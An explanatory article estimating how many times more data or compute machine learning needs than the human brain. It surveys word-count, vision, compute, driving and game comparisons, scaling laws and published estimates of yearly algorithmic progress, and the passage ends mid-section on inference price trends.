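# How many years of AI progress separate machine learning from the brain's efficiency

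## The efficiency gap and why it is expressed in years

The efficiency gap between machine learning and the brain is how many times as much data or computation a machine needs as a human to reach comparable performance. In the usual example, a child masters a first language from about a hundred million words, while a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words).

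The figures of 100 million words for a child and 33 trillion tokens for a language model are both round. The first comes from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a report on a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. It starts from an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, which makes 24 million to 84 million by the age of twelve, and rounds the total up. The second comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports how much text it used to train V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in that series.

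A token is the unit into which software cuts text before a model processes it. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens, three of them for the first word. OpenAI's rule of thumb is three-quarters of an English word per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar ratio, with 16.2 billion words of web text becoming 22.9 billion tokens. The count also depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts the text. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compared. An error of a fifth or a quarter hardly matters when the quantities being compared differ by factors of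 a thousand.

At three-quarters of a word each, 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the child's hundred million. This ratio alone doesn't measure the efficiency gap, because the two learners learn different things under different conditions. The model picks up programming languages and legal prose that no child knows. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) points out that the child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, sees and touches the things words refer to, and takes part in the conversations. The size of the gap also depends on the skill. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. Their grammar improved acceptably with more text, but they gained less in meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text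 did. Frank still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests researchers set for language models despite having encountered far less language than the models have.

### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Data efficiency, which many papers call sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs to reach that level.

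A learner can be data-efficient without being compute-efficient, or the reverse. Suppose two students get the same mark in an exam. Anna read ten textbooks once each, while Ben read a single textbook thirty times. Ben needed a tenth of the material but three times the reading, so if pages read stand in for computation, he was ten times as data-efficient as Anna and a third as compute-efficient. Machines can also make up for less data with more computation. The BabyLM rules let contestants train their models on the same text repeatedly without counting the repeats as extra data, although every pass takes as much computation as the first.

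People often cite a third measure, energy, in the brain's favour. Energy use depends as much on the chip or neuron as on the learning method, so it belongs to a separate question.

### How a language model learns, and what the learning costs

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. (The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.) With the natural logarithms that Kaplan and colleagues use, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. The software then calculates which way to move each parameter to lower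 the loss, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch of text.

The cost of this follows from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, because, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) explains, the software must trace the error back to the parameters and also to the inputs of each layer. Two operations forward and four backward make six, so that

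C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The unit of C is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the others around it. Kaplan and colleagues judged that part small for the models and text lengths they studied, but it grows with the length of the text.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion to process each token, so N is 49 billion. Applying the rule to its 33 trillion training tokens gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP.

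The formula also links the two kinds of efficiency. A method that needed a thousandth of the tokens to train a model of the same size, using each token once, would also need a thousandth of the training compute. Compute doesn't fall in proportion when the saving in data comes from repeated passes, as with Ben, or from a larger model.

### The scaling law

How much performance does a given N and D buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI laboratory DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

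L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor could not always know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and it shrinks as the size, N, grows. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data, and it shrinks as the amount of data, D, grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

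Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from the original charts and found that the published constants fitted it badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Because the exponents are small, loss falls slowly as models and datasets grow. With β at 0.366, doubling the data removes only 22% of the data penalty, and halving that penalty takes between six and seven times as much text.

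Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D to minimize the loss for a fixed C. Since C depends on the product of the two, a bigger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal.

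They tested this with two models. Gopher was an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a new model, a quarter of the size, which they trained with the same compute on more than four times as much text. The table shows the corrected formula applied to both.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
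| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, even though the difference in their losses looks tiny.

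Chinchilla's training recipe was more compute-efficient than Gopher's but less data-efficient. According to the formula, a model of Chinchilla's size would have matched Gopher's loss after about 630 billion tokens, using roughly half of Gopher's compute but twice its data.

The token counts of current models are therefore a poor guide to the least data a machine could need. Developers often go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, over 110 per parameter. The comparison is loose, since the rule of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. A developer who cared only about saving data would train a larger model on fewer tokens.

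Making a model larger can reduce the data it needs only up to a point. As N grows without limit, the size penalty vanishes but the data penalty remains. By the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss, roughly a seventh of what Chinchilla used. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small models used to fit the formula, and it assumes that no text is repeated. Even so, a factor of seven is small compared with a gap of a thousand or more, and the rest would have to come from methods that change the constants themselves.

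### From a ratio to a number of years

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute or data needed for a given performance. The Chinchilla recipe is a modest example, since it didn't require a new kind of network. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to it from the older advice cut the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's size, and by a factor of 4 for the largest models of the time. One contributor to Gradient Updates, an opinion newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for much of the progress.

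Compute scaling, by contrast, means that developers buy more and better chips and use more operations on their largest models. Chip sales are a rough guide to the pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though this includes computing power used to run models as well as train them. More chips let developers reach a given level of performance despite the efficiency gap, but they don't narrow it.

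Effective compute is the physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a developer uses four times as many operations as a year ago, and its methods now need a third of the operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. A model trained this year should then perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute. Multiplying the two is valid only if better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models, which is disputed.

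A yearly rate of progress converts an efficiency ratio into a number of years. If machine learning is a thousand times less efficient than a human and improves by a factor of 6 a year, the gap closes in just under four years. If it improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same gap takes about 26 years to close. An error in the rate can therefore matter more than an error in the gap. At 6x a year, a gap ten times larger adds only about 15 months. The rate also has to measure the same thing as the ratio. The familiar comparison with a child concerns data, whereas most estimates of yearly progress concern compute.

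People draw two opposite conclusions about how the gap would close. Some think the field would match the brain after some years of its usual improvement, through many separate gains of familiar size, and that the yearly figures would show nothing unusual when it happened. Others think the brain learns in a way that current methods lack, and that finding it would bring many years' worth of progress in a single step. Earlier yearly rates would then be little help in predicting when that step would come.

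## How large the gap is estimated to be

Estimates of the efficiency gap range from nearly a million to less than one, where a ratio below one means the machine needed less than the human. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things. Some count only words, some also count what a child sees, and others count arithmetic operations instead of data.

### Counting words

Frank estimates upper and lower limits on how many words a person takes in. At most, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and roughly 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a well-read twenty-year-old may have taken in 400 million. A child in a home with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five. Frank points out that even this child can learn the rules of a new board game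 at school.

Frank puts the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at 500 billion tokens, and rounds Chinchilla's to a trillion. GPT-3's total is 1,250 times the number of words the well-read adult has taken in, and Chinchilla's is about 170,000 times the number for the five-year-old from the quiet home. These ratios give Frank's range of three to five orders of magnitude.

These ratios are higher for newer models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 25 trillion words, which is over 60,000 times what the well-read adult has encountered and 4 million times what the five-year-old has heard. V4-Pro can do far more than Chinchilla could, so the higher ratios don't mean that machine learning has become less efficient since Chinchilla.

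One of the leaders of Google's Gemini models gave a rounder figure, a factor of a thousand, in a conversation around the company's 2026 developer conference. Reposts credit it to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, credits it to his colleague Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels aren't fully reliable, since they assign the same joke about having twins to two different people. The speaker said a language model needs a thousand times as much data as a highly capable human to reach roughly similar capabilities, and compared a billion words heard in a lifetime with trillions for a model. A billion is more than twice Frank's highest figure, and a thousand times a billion is only one trillion, far less than V4-Pro's training text. The factor of a thousand is therefore better taken as an experienced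 engineer's rough judgment than as a count.

The highest of these estimates comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood if each word is one token. He compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading model. Ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and a hundred trillion would give 500,000. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold.

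All these counts start at birth. In the Google conversation, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Gemini's leaders, objected that evolution has already trained us. Shazeer replied that the "source code", meaning the genome, is small. Patel similarly argues that evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model, because the genome holds about 3 gigabytes while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. His figure overestimates the genome, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes. A small genome could still specify a very good way of learning, but nobody has a defensible estimate of how many words to add to the child's total to account for that.

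Patel also compares students with models that have finished their initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program rewards its successful attempts. The model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. The objection about evolution applies less to this comparison, because the model has already trained on trillions of tokens. However, the comparison measures repetition rather than data, since the model generates the attempts itself.

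### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even after adding the 16 years the teenager spent learning how the physical world behaves, Patel estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than the self-driving developers Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Mileage figures in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles while supervising its driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Tesla's total is about 3,700 times that, which agrees with Patel, but Waymo's is only about 75 times that, unless one also counts the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation. Compared with the teenager's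 20 hours of driving practice alone, the ratios are about 330,000 for Waymo and 17 million for Tesla.

Both mileages are higher than the minimum the software could have learned from, because the model has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, and a small model needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance.

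Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post criticises, agrees in the comments that a teenager's earlier life should count. But he writes that no general learning method known today could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If he is right, no ratio can properly express this gap, because a machine with equal experience would fail to learn the task at all.

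### Counting what a child sees

Counting visual data can reverse the comparison. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received 10 bytes a second through each of 2 million optic nerve fibres, or about 1,150 terabytes in total. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so by this estimate the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

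An appendix to the LessWrong post extends the calculation to the age of twelve and corrects three of its inputs.

| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Information per nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | about 10 bits a second |
| Multiplier for having two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Visual data by age 12 | about 3,450 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
| Text for a large model | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
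| Child's data divided by model's | about 170 | about 4 |

The largest correction rests on Koch and colleagues' 2006 measurements of guinea pig retinas. They estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre each second, where LeCun had assumed 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds little information. Developers now train models on up to 40 trillion tokens.

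The corrected ratio rises from 4 to about 15 if one counts the text by its information content, about 4 bits per token, instead of the 16 bits needed to store each token. This comparison favours the child because it removes the redundancy from the text but leaves much of it in the visual data, such as repeated views of the same bedroom wall over several years.

Patel also counts the senses but gets a very different estimate, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Across his ranges, the model still receives roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much as the human. The estimates differ almost entirely because they convert sensory input into tokens differently. A hundred billion tokens over a childhood's 100,000 waking hours is about 280 tokens a second, while the corrected figure for the eyes, at 4 bits per token, is 3 million a second. Nobody knows how many tokens a second of vision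 should count as, and the choice changes the ratio by four orders of magnitude.

Comparing people with and without sight or hearing avoids the problem of units. Byrnes argues that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and over 99.5% is visual or auditory, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. If people can lose nearly all sensory data without losing general intelligence, the quantity of that data can't explain why humans learn from so few words.

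This argument depends heavily on Byrnes's percentages, which he says he didn't double-check. The guess in the LessWrong appendix is that hearing, touch and the other senses together would roughly double the visual total. If so, a blind child would still receive a great deal of data. The argument does show that one can't simply add bits from the eyes to bits from a page as though people learned the same things from both. Byrnes also says that anyone who counts a child's vision should count the images in a model's training data.

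### Counting operations

The human side of the compute ratio starts from an estimate of how fast a computer would have to run to match the brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most is to estimate how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

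A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning to that age takes about 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, or about 20 and 500 times the human figure. These ratios vary widely across Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP per second.

| Brain's FLOP a second | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | GPT-4 divided by human | Grok 4 divided by human |
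|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

In the bottom row, GPT-4 used less computation than a person does. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP a second, even Grok 4 would have used a two-thousandth of the human total.

Carlsmith stresses that he estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and that the most efficient way of doing them might look nothing like the brain. The length of the lifetime matters much less, since counting only waking hours up to age 18 would raise every ratio about threefold. As with word counts, the models and people being compared don't perform equally. GPT-4 and Grok 4 know more than any one person but still fail at things that most people find easy.

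The gap in compute is far smaller than the gap in words. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 250,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, but the training took about 10^25 FLOP, only ten times the total for a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's central rate, a child's brain performs roughly ten thousand times as many operations for each word it hears as V4-Pro performed for each word of its training text, though the brain is also doing much else at the same time. On these numbers, the brain is extremely data-efficient but only moderately compute-efficient.

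Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, puts the gap between AI and human learning efficiency at five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, well above the ratios of 20 and 500. His figure appears to come from a calculation in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. The calculation uses the same 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime but compares it with 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. The 10^29 figure assumes that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, which accounts for the whole difference between the ratios of 500 and 100,000.

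The calculation also assumes that each of GPT-6's operations would be about as useful as one of the brain's. If GPT-6 had turned out much more capable than a person, the gap at equal performance would be smaller than five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's, but these gains go beyond the gap with humans.

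### Games

In games, one can compare how long people and programs have played. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the Grandmaster rank after imitating about 18 years of recorded human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. The LessWrong post derives the second figure from the speed and duration of the training. It also notes that a person can become competitive in well under a year, so AlphaStar played more than 13,000 times as long.

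EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is at the other extreme. It learns a model of how a game responds to each action, uses that model to plan ahead before it moves, and reanalyzes its earlier play as it improves. On a test of 26 Atari games that allows about two hours of play per game, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark and its mean score was 2.43 times.

The average combines very different results across games. According to the post, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, often by a wide margin. It scored 62,000 in Asterix against the human's 8,500, and 23,000 in Demon Attack against 2,000. It also won easily at Crazy Climber. But it scored only 100 in Private Eye, where the human had about 70,000, and 2,000 in Seaquest against 42,000. In nine games, including Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Freeway, the human beat every learning system in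 the comparison. The machine tends to win games where quick reactions earn frequent points and to lose games where the player must explore a maze, wait patiently or plan far ahead for a rare reward.

Human players also start out knowing that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues tested how much this helps in a 2018 experiment that the LessWrong post describes. When they disguised the objects in a simple platform game, the time people took to finish it rose about tenfold, from under 2 minutes to over 20.

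Byrnes doubts that two hours is the right figure for a system that rehearses. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only a hundred real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People replay their experiences too, but they take in little new information while doing so, so replay takes the place of some new data instead of adding to it. If EfficientZero V2's rehearsals are counted, as Byrnes's approach requires, its advantage over the human shrinks or disappears.

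### From 10x to 10,000x

The table sorts the estimates by the middle of each range, from the largest gap to the smallest.

| Estimate | Human side | Machine side | Machine divided by human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year-old and V4-Pro | 100 million words | 25 trillion words | 250,000 |
| Patel, language | 200 million tokens | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 50,000 to nearly 1 million |
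| Forethought, compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP, hypothetical | 100,000 |
| Frank, language | 6 million to 400 million words | 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens | 1,250 to 170,000 |
| AlphaStar | under a year of play | 13,300 years of play | over 13,000 |
| Patel, driving | 16 years of life and 20 hours of practice | data used by Waymo and Tesla | at least 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Shazeer, language | a billion words | trillions of words | 1,000 |
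| Patel, language and senses | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 100 to 10,000 |
| Grok 4, compute | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 |
| GPT-4, compute | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 |
| EfficientZero V2 | human benchmark score | two hours of play per game | below 1 in 15 of 26 games |
| LessWrong post, vision and text | 300 terabytes seen | 80 terabytes of text | 0.07 to 0.25 |

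A range of 10x to 10,000x is a reasonable starting point for converting the gap into years. It covers both central compute ratios, Shazeer's estimate of 1,000x, the lower part of Frank's range, and Patel's estimate that includes the senses.

Most of the estimates above the range count only words and leave out the child's other experience and the extra subjects that the models learn. Correcting for this should lower the ratios, though nobody can say by how much. Patel estimates that larger models alone would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of about ten. Forethought's figure falls outside the range because it describes a model that nobody had built, and AlphaStar's does because it counts self-play by a program that started without a child's years of experience.

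Among the estimates that put the gap below 10x, the one based on EfficientZero V2's wins covers only a few arcade games, so it is weak evidence about learning a language or a profession. The estimate that includes vision treats a bit from the eye as equal to a bit of text, which is hard to defend. The high end of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP per second, is harder to dismiss. If the brain's work takes that much compute, current models have little or no compute gap left to close, however large their data gap is.

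At Carlsmith's central rate, the compute ratios for existing models lie between 10 and 500, while most of the estimates of 1,000 and above concern data. If Patel's figure for language is right, the top of the range is 100 times higher.

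## How fast algorithms have gained compute efficiency

Researchers measure gains in compute efficiency by picking a level of performance and tracking how much training compute it takes to reach that level as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the score of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the right category 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

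Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular open-source networks and measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which they describe as efficiency doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. The savings came from fewer passes through the training photographs and fewer operations per photograph. The annual rate doesn't depend much on how long AlexNet was trained. Its developers ran through the photographs 90 times, although the network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Had they stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30x instead of 44x, but over seven years this lowers the annual factor only from 1.7x to 1.6x.

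The choice of performance target matters more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with somewhat more compute. When the target is hard, the old network might need an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical formula to many networks and found that the compute needed for a given ImageNet score halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.5x a year (2^(12/9)), with an interval of 1.4x to 8x.

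### Adding time to the scaling law

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues took the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for over 400 models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of these, they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on one of three standard test texts. Newer models were usually also larger and trained on more data, so the researchers needed a formula to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale.

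They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The new constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If b is 0.9, for instance, a model published one year later learns as much from its training text as an earlier model would have learned from e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much text.

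Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows each year by a factor of e^a × e^b, or e^(a+b). In the researchers' preferred version of the formula, a is about 0.06 and b is about 0.9, so effective size grows by 6% a year and effective data by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the two gives 2.6x a year. The researchers' headline estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which is 2.7x a year and which people usually round to 3x. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

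The sum of a and b is much more certain than either constant alone, because when the researchers refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data, a high value of a tended to come with a low value of b. The result is fairly good evidence that compute efficiency improved, but it doesn't establish that data efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year.

The researchers also tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit give a similar central estimate of the halving time, 7.8 months, but a far wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would mean an efficiency gain of about 250x a year. As another check, the researchers looked for later models that matched an older one and compared their training compute directly. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1x a year), every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3x) and every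 14.9 months for Megatron-LM (1.7x), so for language models too, the estimated gain depends on which model is being matched.

At the estimated rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. The researchers caution that they don't see a reduction nearly that large in their data. They also doubt that current methods could make a tiny model match a huge one, since some innovations help only at large scale.

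A more serious objection is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho concedes in a 2026 issue of Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter that this assumption is false. He reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that applies to the exponent a + b, efficiency would have improved by only about 1.1x a year. Ho also uses updated data to calculate a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, from 1.5x to 64x, with the central figure still at 3x.

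### From text prediction to test scores

A model's loss is only indirectly related to how well it solves a maths problem or fixes a program. Test scores are closer to what people care about, but most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 results from 179 models.

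Each model has a capability score, and each test has a difficulty score on the same scale. A model's expected result on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Because many models were run on several tests, their results place old, easy tests and new, hard ones on one scale. On this scale, OpenAI's original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60, and GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting scores 2.65.

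The second step relates capability to training compute:

S = k × ln C + q

S is the capability score, C the training compute, k the effect of compute on capability, and q the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to the capability score.

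With k fixed, q for the frontier models (the most capable ones at each date) rose by 0.297 points a year. To gain 0.297 points from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The compute needed for a given capability score therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

This estimate is very sensitive to k, which is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an annual factor of 4x, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Across the three generations, the 95% intervals range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

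A separate 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker was about 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x. Like the capability scores, it includes some of the gains from post-training, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning after a model's initial training on text. None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it.

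### Catching up with a model that already exists

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a frontier model has already reached. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that were on the frontier of training-compute efficiency. The resulting rates range from 16x to 60x a year, including gains from post-training.

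These lines are erratic because they pass through few points. Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that the line for one capability level implies a gain of 30,000x a year. He also compares GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, performed about as well, and used roughly five times the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to over 200 million-fold in a year. Differences between two companies' habits can produce such a result without any new discovery. According to Ho, MIRI's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

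A few odd models don't seem to explain the whole result. In the comments on the post's LessWrong copy, its author points to three capability levels that don't include those models, where the compute requirement still fell 16x to 26x a year. Commenters gave other reasons to think the estimate is too high. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on tests, and the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses more computation for each answer.

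Even without such distortions, catching up should be quicker than advancing the frontier. A developer behind the frontier knows the goal is achievable and can often copy published methods. It can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, but took only 3% of the compute to train. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's training is counted. But distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach those abilities for the first time, because BERT had to be trained first, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

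Frontier models can't be distilled from a stronger model, because none exists. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of 6x a year, because compute spent outside a model's final training run, such as on its teacher, might distort the relationship between capability and training compute. Their estimate also depends on which models are selected. It rose to 9x a year when they followed the models with the best algorithms and data at each date instead of the most capable models. MIRI's method likewise follows the most compute-efficient models, whereas a company trying to build the best model in the world may waste a good deal of compute.

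The frontier rates are the better guide for a comparison with the brain. Training a model with little compute to copy one that took much more doesn't show that a machine can now learn the same abilities from scratch with that little compute.

### The cost of running a model

Other estimates concern the cost of running a finished model, which depends on the model's size and the length of its answers but not on how long the developer trained it.

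Running efficiency and training efficiency can change by different amounts. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about a quarter of the operations per token to run, but training a model of that size to match Gopher's loss would have taken about half of Gopher's training compute. The same change in training recipe counts as a fourfold gain in running efficiency and a twofold gain in training efficiency. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that developers can cut running compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for training. This would raise running efficiency and lower training efficiency without a new algorithm.

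A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. This may let it reach a given test score with less training, but each answer takes more compute.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured running costs through prices. They took the number of tokens that models used on a test, multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, and followed the result from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

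ln(price) = c₀ + c₁ × score + c₂ × t

where t is time in years and the score is on a logarithmic scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The constant c₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−c₂) a year.

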